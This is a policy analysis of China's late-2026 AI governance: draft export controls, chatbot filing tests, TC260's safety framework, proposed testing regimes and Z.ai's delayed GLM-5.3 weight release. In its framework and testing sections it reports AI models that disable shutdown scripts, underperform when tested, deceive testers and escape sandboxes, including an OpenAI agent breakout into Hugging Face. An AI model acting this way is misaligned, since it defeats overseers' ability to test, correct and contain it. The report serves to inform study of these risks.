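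ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The ministry gave a similar explanation, telling reporters that it wanted to understand demand for exports, manage them more scientifically and guard against potential risks. The technology site IT之家 (2026) reprinted its answers in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*. On the levels of evidence, the registration requirement is a written rule in force, though it mostly requires information.

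Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and no report of its adoption had appeared by early December. Two law firms' notes from that time, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), describe it as a proposal. They are weak evidence that it had not been adopted, because the firms seem to have written both before the deadline and posted them later.

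A wait of a few weeks would be normal in any case. In January 2025 the ministry was consulting on adding a battery technology to the catalogue, according to Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025), a Chinese legal guide. The revised list appeared in July and included several battery technologies, according to a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). At the same pace, the AI entries would take effect around April 2027.

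Even then, outsiders might see little of how the ministry used its power. Under the existing system, a company applies to the provincial commerce department before it signs an export contract, and officials review the technology. If they agree, the company signs the contract and then applies for the licence. The Mondaq guide notes that the public has no way to look up the results, and that companies have rarely applied for and received licences for restricted technologies. A refusal on safety grounds could easily go unnoticed unless the company or its customer talked about it.

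### Publishing the weights is easier than selling them

Under the draft, a company's obligations would depend on how its model leaves China. The table covers a model that falls under the large-model entry but none of the bans.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Trains the model in China or offers it to Chinese users | Outside the rule |
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | Outside the rule |
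| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| Installs it on a foreign company's servers | An export that needs a licence |
| Publishes its weights for the first time | An export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the rule |

The ministry said in its answers that exports under an automatic licence could basically go ahead as soon as the company reports them. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that companies can't rely on this yet, because the exemptions depend on the final catalogue and on procedures that the ministries still have to issue.

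A company that installs a model for one foreign bank would need an ordinary licence, but a company that gives the same weights to everybody, including criminals, could get an automatic one. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards. If the ministry's main fear were misuse of large models, it would presumably be strictest about publication.

The order makes more sense if the aim is to keep foreign companies from buying Chinese technology while preserving open models' popularity abroad. It also makes sense if officials think publication is valuable enough to accept the danger. Someone who took misuse seriously could make that judgement, but they would probably want test results before granting the licence, and the ministry's explanation doesn't mention any.

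Officials had discussed harsher options. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) described closed-door talks that the Commerce Ministry had led since June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The Financial Times reported that one idea was to limit foreigners' ability to download weights, according to Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026). October's draft is much gentler. The ministry says it listened to major companies beforehand, and they may well have persuaded it to soften the rules.

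In the short run, the draft could speed up releases. It exempts technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk points out gives companies an incentive to publish their largest models before the catalogue becomes final. A count of releases this winter might therefore be higher because of a measure that officials had justified on safety grounds.

### Dangerous technology or valuable technology?

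The Commerce Ministry puts misuse and human control first among its reasons for the AI entries. In a more general passage, it also mentions guarding against "loss of control" of technology and its improper spread, and says China wants to work with other countries on both risks.

Parts of the draft fit this explanation well. The draft bans the export of AI that generates malicious code, changes it automatically to avoid detection and can attack critical systems. AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities would need a licence if it met certain benchmarks. Outside AI, the draft bans the export of techniques for making disease-causing microbes more dangerous. A government that cared only about commercial advantage would have less reason to include these rules.

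When the ministry explains how AI could fall into the wrong hands, it names malicious-code generation, not large models in general. The large-model entry could still be justified on safety grounds. A model with trillions of parameters may have dangerous abilities that nobody has found yet, so controlling its weights would be a sensible precaution. The US government gave much the same reason for its own rule.

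But the ranking test is hard to explain in this way. A model would need an export licence if it were among the ten safest in the world, or among the ten most efficient to train. Foreign buyers would want both qualities, and a high safety rank is hardly a reason to consider a model dangerous. The draft also restricts some tools for detecting AI-generated images and video, although people abroad could use them to protect themselves from deepfakes.

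The test is also relative. A model that could help to make a biological weapon would lose its top-ten status once ten other models overtook it, even though it would be just as capable of helping. A relative test could be justified on safety grounds, because restricting a model achieves little once better ones are freely available elsewhere. But the ministry says it will update the catalogue to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, which suggests that it is protecting a lead.

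ChinaTalk sorts the AI entries by whether they seem meant to protect intellectual property or state security. It puts frontier models, chip designs and computing clusters under intellectual property, and cyber capabilities, sensitive training data and translation of minority languages under state security. Deepfake detectors and AI agents fall in between. It adds that Xi doesn't regard the two aims as separate, citing his 2020 statement that protecting intellectual property matters to national security. Official talk of "security" is therefore even weaker evidence of a fear of losing control of AI.

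Two Chinese news articles support this reading, explaining the draft without mentioning runaway AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites analysts who want to protect national security and prevent an outflow of core technologies. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), in the Hong Kong outlet 香港01, describes the list as a declaration that leading technologies are national assets and as leverage against American chip controls. Neither is a statement of the ministry's private motives.

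The other items in Announcement 48 are probably the best evidence of why it covers AI. They include advanced solar cells and the production of silicon for them, which pose no risk of loss of control. The ministry does cite defence uses for solar technology, but China is strong in most of the fields on the list, and recent additions to the same catalogue concerned rare earths, magnets and batteries.

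The draft as a whole is therefore some evidence that officials worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its large-model entry is much weaker evidence of safety concern, close in strength to the 50–40 example. The entry would be stronger evidence if the final catalogue made automatic licences for open weights depend on a dangerous-capability test, because the wish to protect technology would then explain it less well.

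### Training and release inside China

The draft does not limit the size of the models Chinese companies may train or restrict their release within China. The ministry says the central question is whether restricted technology leaves China. A laboratory could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and offer it to a billion Chinese users without being subject to the export rule, though it would still have to complete the filing.

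The rule could affect training indirectly, because companies that want foreign customers might keep their models under 2 trillion parameters or remove important data from their training sets. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the proposed restrictions are likely to hamper development, since laboratories keep training larger models. But a smaller model might be just as dangerous, and these changes would count as constraint only if safety concern were behind the rule, which is doubtful for the large-model entry.

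Chinese legal scholars have gone further than the government and proposed domestic licences for AI. In August 2023, a group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first version of a *Model Artificial Intelligence Law*. The state would keep a "negative list" of AI products and services, and anyone developing or providing something on the list would need a permit. Everything else would need only registration. How much AI the permits covered would depend on what officials put on the list.

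A second group of scholars, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft law in March 2024. The draft would place extra duties on developers of "critical AI", a category broad enough to include large foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build products on.

Neither draft has any legal force. China's cabinet, the State Council, listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan no longer named one. China's legislature instead amended the Cybersecurity Law, which has included a general article on AI since January 2026. The article provides for research support and better risk monitoring, but it sets no compute threshold and requires no licence. If a national law were to introduce a domestic licence, the bill would probably appear first in one of the State Council's annual plans, well before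 companies had to apply.

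## Must Chinese developers test for dangerous capabilities before release?

Chinese developers must test a public AI service before launching it, but no rule in force by early December 2026 appears to require them to test for dangerous capabilities. The compulsory tests mostly check whether a chatbot produces forbidden text, especially about politics.

The CAC can already refuse a launch, so China could require a dangerous-capability test without creating a new licensing system. Officials would still have to decide what the test contains, who runs it and which results would stop a release. Since 2025 they have written a lot about the dangers but much less about how to test for them.

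### How a company gets a chatbot approved

The filing system is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company must file if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and officials can apply that description to practically any chatbot.

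The company first assesses its own service, though The Straits Times reported that Chinese standards also allow third-party assessments. It then applies to the CAC's provincial office with the assessment report, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for the people who label training data. Provincial officials review the application and try out the model, and the CAC's headquarters makes the final decision.

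TC260 set out the technical requirements in February 2024 in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard has governed the assessment since November 2025 and takes the same approach. The 2024 version has these minimums:

| What the assessor checks | Size of question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering all the listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
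| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by hand | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

The model is also tested on questions it should answer, because otherwise a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything about Chinese history or politics. Regulators want the chatbot to discuss these subjects in an approved way.

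The CAC can reject an application and can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. It reports that 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024. But it publishes the names of only the services it accepts, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever refused one because of a severe risk.

### Mostly a test of content

In the 2024 version, TC260 lists 31 risks in five groups:

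- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state, the promotion of terrorism, and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial offences, such as revealing trade secrets
- seven ways of violating people's rights, including their privacy
- two kinds of unreliable answer in specialised services, such as medical advice

An assessor could ask for a nerve agent recipe under the heading of terrorism, but the list doesn't require it. TC260 did advise companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. But it attached no questions or pass marks to this advice. The first national standards on AI security, which officials finalised in 2025, didn't supply these either. AI Safety in China noted that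 the standards still focused on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

Adding weapons to the list would achieve little by itself, because the 90% pass mark applies to a model's average score. Suppose TC260 added biological weapons as a 32nd risk and required 20 questions about them, the minimum it set in 2024 for the less sensitive risks. Those questions would make up 1% of a bank of 2,000. A model that answered all of them dangerously would lose about one percentage point and could still pass. A test for help with weapons would need its own pass mark, probably much higher than 90%.

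A more basic problem is that the filing tests measure whether a model refuses, not what it can do. A model may refuse every question in the bank and still help somebody who finds the right wording. If its weights are public, a user can also train it to stop refusing. Testers looking for dangerous capabilities therefore try to get the model's best performance. For cyberattacks, they might have it attack a practice network. For loss of control, they might give it a task in a sealed environment and see whether it disables the script meant to shut it down.

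### Internal models and downloads

The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a model and use it in its own research for months before having to file anything.

This exemption is a serious gap if the worry is loss of control, because a model can cause harm before anybody launches it. In July 2026, during OpenAI's own cybersecurity testing, the company's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as Colville recounts in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. A check just before public launch would have come too late, so China's filing system would not have helped against a similar accident at a Chinese laboratory.

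The rules are less clear about downloadable weights. The Interim Measures regulate services, and a company that uploads weights is not obviously offering one. Anyone who uses the weights to run a chatbot for the Chinese public has to file. In its 2024 requirements, TC260 also told companies to build their services only on foundation models that had been through filing, so a developer that wants Chinese business customers has a reason to file even if the law doesn't clearly require it.

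In practice, the leading Chinese developers also run public chatbots, so officials have probably examined many of their models in some form. But they would have examined a service with its filters and safeguards in place. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filters, and may be outside China.

### What TC260 changed in its framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework shows the clearest change in official thinking. TC260 released version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

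In version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 treated loss of control mostly as a future danger. The Straits Times reported that TC260 had revised its 2024 scenario of an AI competing with humans for control so that it began with a sudden "leap" in intelligence. TC260 also added a principle of preventing loss of control. In People's Daily's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the new aim of keeping the technology under human control a "major leap" in governance.

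A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) described the danger much more concretely. A new entry covers models whose behaviour departs from what people expect. To finish a task, such a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around security measures, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. The framework cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they detected that they were being tested, or escaped from their test environment and broke into real systems outside it.

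This matters in practice because testers can check whether today's model obeys a shutdown command, but they can't test it for a sudden leap in intelligence. TC260 also says these behaviours pose new challenges for the validity of safety evaluations. If a model can tell that it is being tested, a high score on a question bank is weaker evidence that it is safe.

In the preface, TC260 says AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this will exceed human foresight and control. It also wants research into shared norms for catastrophic AI risks, but in the same passage it calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

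TC260 also became more specific about open weights. In version 2.0, it warned that flaws in an open model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. It proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. In version 3.0, TC260 says that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because their makers set the rules alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. The passage describes safety problems with both kinds of model but gives no reason to prefer that a powerful model stay closed.

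In version 2.0, published in 2025, TC260 warned that extremists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommended that developers keep sensitive material on these weapons and on missiles out of their training data. Version 3.0 has a separate category for AI's effect on cybersecurity, which covers both criminals who use AI to carry out attacks and agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate goal.

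The changes on testing are harder to interpret. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that Version 2.0 introduced five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious". The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Version 3.0 keeps these three factors. They are sensible for a medical chatbot, but could understate the danger of a very capable model that only its developer's staff use, because it would rate low on two of the three.

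Version 3.0 also gives a larger role to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies can test products under relaxed rules. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, TC260 proposes entry conditions for each sector and specifies when participants would be exempt from liability. Officials could use such trials to learn how a model behaves before wider release, or to let companies launch sooner.

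The same article summarises a new appendix on agents. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a human should approve high-risk actions. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and end its running processes. These are good precautions for a business that uses agents, but they apply mostly after release.

Some of the additions have little to do with severe risks. TC260's list of "inherent" AI safety risks includes the possibility that certain countries will cut off China's supply of chips and software. The remedy for that risk, as in Chen Yixin's article, is more Chinese technology. The list's growing length is therefore not a good measure of growing concern about loss of control.

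Neither version is legally binding. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 nonregulatory guidance, and version 3.0 is the same kind of document from the same committee. The framework can still influence companies indirectly, because TC260 turns parts of its frameworks into national standards that regulators in each sector can then adapt. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that, since finishing its rules on generative AI, the CAC has preferred this route to rushing out new binding laws. TC260 moved quickly for a standards committee, inviting organisations to help write a standard on risk grading ten days after it released version 2.0, but grading risks is not the same as testing for dangerous capabilities.

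### Steps towards a binding duty

Several government bodies took steps in 2026 that could lead to compulsory testing.

| Step | Status in early December 2026 | Dangerous-capability test? |
|---|---|---|
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | In force since January | None required |
| Policy on AI agents, May | Issued as policy guidelines | None specified |
| Industry ministry's safety benchmark, July | Announced, with voluntary participation | Absent from its six main dimensions |
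| CAC's warnings, September | Statements only | None required |
| Mandatory standard on agent safety | In drafting | Not yet known |
| Development commission's safety standards, November | Proposed | Not yet known |

The Cybersecurity Law has the most legal force of these but the least effect on testing. AI Safety in China describes the new article as mainly a policy signal. The article creates no new binding obligations for developers and doesn't directly address particular risks, such as the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It may mainly give regulators something to cite when they write more detailed rules.

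The policy on agents, which the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued jointly, is more specific. It lists "operational loss of control" as a risk, and developers are supposed to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. A developer could hardly do this well without testing its agents, but an instruction to improve is difficult to enforce because almost any company can point to some improvement.

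The mandatory standard on agent safety may matter more. *The Standard* reported in September that China had begun drafting it, and that Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, thought it would be the first of its kind in the world. Most Chinese AI standards are only recommended, although regulators can make companies follow them in practice. But Chinese law bars companies from selling products or providing services that fail a mandatory standard.

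TC260's report on everyday agent failures gives some idea of what the standard might contain. AI Safety in China points out that the report also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The final standard would include at least part of a test for loss of control if it required developers to prove that these controls work on a capable model, but it would be ordinary cybersecurity if it dealt only with passwords and data leaks.

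In July the industry ministry's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre announced a benchmark for generative AI and began recruiting companies to help build it. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Testers will send models large numbers of automated inputs and try to "jailbreak" them, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards.

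The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's filing requirements, so the centre has probably adopted TC260's list. If so, the benchmark would give companies a more standardised way to pass the existing assessment but would add little on weapons or loss of control. The jailbreak tests could still be useful, because a safeguard that works against one kind of forbidden request may work against others.

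Two months later the CAC was publicly warning of much more serious dangers. Wang Lihong, the CAC official who complained about misleading foreign reports, said on 1 September that frontier models required particular vigilance because they could escape from sandboxes, get around safety limits and attack real systems. Concordia AI also reported that month that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. The CAC runs the filing system, so its warnings matter more than those of a ministry with no power over launches. It could follow them up by changing the assessment, but until it does, a company can pass without having addressed either loss of control or the biological risks.

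The National Development and Reform Commission announced the broadest plan. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a senior official there, said the commission was speeding up AI legislation and would develop safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as Báo Mới reported in *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. Officials would review the rules regularly and drop provisions that were no longer suitable. Developers would have to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. They would also get a transition period and regulatory sandboxes to make compliance easier.

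The words "whole life" matter because the filing system begins at launch. Standards that started with development could apply to training and internal use, where no Chinese rule currently requires a safety test. But the plan had no timetable or finished rules when AiSeek published *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). News reports described the plan as one of the most comprehensive efforts anywhere to prevent AI from escaping human control. That may be right, but Wang also spoke about data, computing power, key applications and jobs, and a law on all of these could easily postpone frontier testing.

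China's plans to regulate frontier AI have become more specific, though a sceptic could say that regulation has seemed imminent for years. In 2024 officials had only a scenario. By late 2026 they were drafting a mandatory standard, and a regulator had publicly named the behaviour it feared. This is some evidence that regulation is coming, but a draft standard that included tests for dangerous capabilities would be much stronger evidence.

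### Who would run the tests?

CnAISDA's name suggests that it might test models, but in 2025 it was a coalition of existing institutions, without the staff or budget of a testing agency. Singer and colleagues found that its listed telephone number and address were both at Tsinghua University. It is unclear whether CnAISDA can now test models itself.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, has tested whether models help users with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and whether they manipulate people. So it would probably need less preparation than most Chinese institutions to run a dangerous-capability test. But it also develops models, and companies such as DeepSeek might object to giving an unreleased model to a competitor.

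CAICT has less of that problem, and it already works with the companies through the industry alliance. But it belongs to the industry ministry, while the CAC decides on filings. If the CAC wanted to refuse a launch because of a test result, it might prefer a tester that reported to it, such as its own data and technology support centre, which Xinhua names among the bodies that drafted version 3.0 of the framework. Rivalry between the two regulators could delay a testing requirement even if both wanted one.

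State testers may also choose to begin with cyberattacks. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models for misuse in cyberattacks and published a long report on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China. The think tank accepted that loss of control was a real risk, but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. Wang Lihong's warning in September 2026 suggests that official opinion may have changed. If it has not, the first compulsory tests would probably focus on cyberattacks.

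Private companies could do some of the testing. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, has assessed DeepSeek's version 4.1 (Global Times, *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*). Such tests are easy to arrange once a model's weights are public. Before then, a tester needs the developer's permission or a legal right to access the model, and the filing rules give no private company that right.

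China therefore seems to have enough technical skill to begin compulsory testing, though Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of existing evaluations is sometimes unclear. But China has no institution with both the ability to run the tests and the authority to stop a release. The quickest solution would be for the CAC to keep the authority and order developers to use an approved laboratory for the tests.

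### Tests as part of emergency response

Dangerous-capability tests could also enter the rules through China's emergency-response system. In September 2025 TC260 published guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. On 9 October 2026 the Party and the cabinet called for technology monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response for AI, as Reuters reported in *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. The document mainly promotes advanced industries, but the Party leadership's support makes it easier for ministries to act.

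The proposal would treat a dangerous test result as an early warning, much as a health authority treats an unusual cluster of infections. Officials would first have to agree on which results should cause alarm, such as a model completing a realistic attack on a power company's network without help. Testers would then check new models for these results. A developer whose model produced one would have to report it, and the authorities could then order more tests, tighter security or a delay.

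A large advantage of this approach over adding questions to the filing assessment is that the duty to act would depend on how dangerous a model is, not on whether the public can use it. The duty could therefore cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally, or one whose weights it is about to publish. Officials would also be extending a system they already understand, and would not have to wait for a national AI law.

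But emergency systems usually respond to harm that has already happened, so they don't easily cover a model that is only capable of harm. AI Safety in China noted that TC260's 2025 guidelines don't explicitly address frontier risks. To cover those risks, the system would need tests, alarm levels and a duty to run the tests before release. Without that duty, a developer could avoid raising an alarm by not testing.

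Outsiders might also see very little of it. Colville says that under rules from 2025, Chinese organisations must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. His example is Z.ai, which built a public list of the software flaws its GLM-5.3 model had found. The list later disappeared from the company's website, and Z.ai now says there that it will publish future findings through state databases.

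In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer discusses a major security incident as the one thing that could turn Beijing against open-weight releases. The episode's introduction compares this scenario to COVID-19 and suggests that China would shut outsiders out and not share what had happened. Foreigners might then notice only that a company had stopped publishing its best models. The disclosure duty that Wang Ruomeng described in November would make such a change much easier to explain if developers had to inform the public as well as the government.

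## Has a Chinese developer held back a model for safety reasons?

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks because the model was so good at cyberattacks. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 and let customers use it through its own services, then published the weights at the end of the month. This is the clearest case so far of a Chinese developer changing a release for a stated safety reason, though the short delay probably did Z.ai little harm.

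### What Z.ai announced

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released in June. All the gains came from post-training, in which a developer trains an existing model further on particular kinds of task. In *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on the hosting platform Hugging Face, Z.ai writes that cyber capability developed faster than it had expected.

Z.ai intended some of that capability. Axios reported that the company had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding vulnerabilities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model's ability to exploit them also improved more than expected.

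Z.ai published these scores for the two models:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding flaws in code and confirming that they are real | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a working attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym | Attack-development tasks completed within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

The CyberGym gain is about 110 more tasks solved out of 1,507. The other two gains, in exploiting known flaws, are much larger.

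Z.ai's ExploitBench figure includes partial credit for each stage of an attack, so a model can get a fair score without completing one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on the same test. It did not reach the last stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, on any of the 41 tasks.

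Z.ai described its plan as a staged release. Selected security partners would evaluate the model first, wider access would follow, and Z.ai would release the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. Only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions, through a "trusted access" programme. According to Baptista and Chen's Reuters report on the launch, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks.

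The partners were credible. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) lists researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities, and security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said this was, "to the best of my knowledge", the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. He did not think Z.ai was moving away from open models. He told Baptista and Chen that the company seemed to be proposing a Chinese version of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving trusted defenders access to its Mythos model, but one that "sees openness as an asset rather than a drawback".

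### What the delay cost

Z.ai withheld much less than the word "delay" suggests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article published on the day of the announcement, says that subscribers to the company's coding plan could already use the model. Subscriptions started at $18 a month. A criminal could have signed up that day, although Z.ai's filters and monitoring would have applied.

A Chinese developer might also have taken close to two weeks anyway. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, a gap of 11 days. The British and American testers give no safety reason for that gap. If 11 days is fairly normal, Z.ai's safety work may have added only a few days, or none.

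The delay may even have earned Z.ai money. Once a company publishes a model's weights, other firms can run the model on their own servers and sell access. The Interconnects writer says he tends to use American hosting services such as Fireworks and Baseten for open-weight models. Until the end of August, anyone who wanted GLM-5.3 had to get it from Z.ai.

The delay also had disadvantages for Z.ai. Some customers who run its models on their own computers may have had to wait, and Interconnects says that this business reportedly helped bring Z.ai's annual recurring revenue to $1 billion. A rival could also have published a better open model in the meantime. Interconnects argues that Chinese laboratories stay near the frontier largely because they release models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If that is right, even a two-week delay was a real departure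 from Z.ai's usual practice.

The share price doesn't settle the question. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on 14 August. But the shares had risen more than 2,000% between the company's listing in January and late June, and investors may just have been hoping for a better model.

### What changed before the weights came out

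Of the three safeguards that Z.ai described, two work only on its own service. The third, training the model to refuse malicious tasks, comes with the download, but users can get around it. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, had pointed this out about GLM-5.2 in July, and Z.ai admitted it in its announcement on X.

So the delay could have made the published weights less dangerous in two main ways. Z.ai could have weakened the model's ability to attack, or given defenders time to repair their software.

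The two weeks of safety work don't seem to have removed GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code. Japan's AI Safety Institute evaluated the model after the weights were released and published its results on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute rated this ability at more than twice that of the model's predecessor, which agrees with the improvement Z.ai had announced on 14 August.

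Z.ai may have improved the refusals during that time, but the press accounts of the later tests don't compare the published weights with the version of 14 August. Z.ai also had a commercial reason not to make the model refuse too much, because a model that helps defenders when its rivals won't is a good product. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents after the guardrails on American models got in the way.

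The second possibility is more promising. Z.ai and its partners said they had found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including operating systems and messaging apps. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), Z.ai rated 1,097 of these vulnerabilities as medium to high severity. Criminals could no longer use the downloaded model to find any flaw that a maintainer had repaired before the end of August.

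But two weeks is not long for that much repair work. Maintainers have to confirm a report, write a fix and get users to install it. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that the researchers who created CyberGym had to sort through 759 crashes by hand to confirm nine previously unknown flaws. Z.ai says it had already verified its own findings, which would save maintainers some of that work. It also started a programme called Open Source Shield to audit selected projects. It is unclear how many flaws had been repaired when the weights came out. A company that mainly wanted to protect defenders could have tied publication to the number of repairs instead of announcing a two-week delay.

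Z.ai also changed its licence. GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the model. IlSoftware.it reports that under GLM-5.3's licence, some companies that sell access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai if their revenue exceeds a certain amount. This is the only restriction that continues after the model is published. It could make large hosting companies more careful, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who runs the model privately and ignores the licence. Because it depends on revenue, it also gives Z.ai some control over its biggest commercial competitors.

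### Publicity and pressure

Comparison with Mythos was good advertising in China even before August. The security company 360 said in June that its vulnerability-finding system had equivalent capabilities, a claim nobody had independently verified when Baptista and Chen wrote. Z.ai compared its scores with Anthropic's and announced its partner programme in language that echoed Project Glasswing, and postponing the release of the weights strengthened the comparison.

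American pressure is another possible explanation. Z.ai was gaining customers among Western developers, and Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, so the company may have wanted to look responsible. But the best-known American complaints came too late to have caused the delay. On 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced its plan, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

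Pressure from Beijing fits the timing better. The Commerce Ministry had been talking with companies about export limits since June, so Z.ai had good reason to show officials that it could publish a powerful model carefully. If the officials were worried about cyberattacks, rather than mainly wanting to keep Chinese technology at home, the delay would still be an effect of safety concern, though more the state's than the company's.

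None of these explanations rules out sincere worry at Z.ai. The delay is better evidence than a pledge because the company named a specific danger and acted on it on a specific date. It is still much weaker evidence than the 60–10 sign. Suppose the delay had a 50% chance of happening if safety concern constrains Chinese developers and a 20% chance if it does not. An observer who initially saw a 20% chance that safety concern constrains them should then raise her estimate to about 38%.

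### GLM-5.3-Flash

On 26 August, while Z.ai was still withholding the weights of GLM-5.3, it released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, and published its weights the same day under an MIT licence. The smaller model has 320 billion parameters, compared with about 750 billion for GLM-5.3. It was already popular under the name Ox Alpha, which Z.ai had used to offer it anonymously on OpenRouter, a website that gives developers access to many models.

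The smaller model also had serious cyber skills. In one of Anthropic's tests, a researcher gave Flash public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working attack. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model, and cost $20.40.

This makes it seem less likely that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 under a settled policy. If it held back weights whenever a model could help with attacks, it would presumably have held back Flash too, or at least explained why Flash was safe to publish. Z.ai may have tested Flash privately and found it much weaker than the flagship. It may also have considered the period under a false name a sufficient trial, although the public was already using the model by then.

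### What outside testers found

CAISI published the first major government assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI combined the results of several cyber benchmarks and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then. It estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier. That frontier included models that only vetted users can get, as Kumari points out, while anyone could download GLM-5.3.

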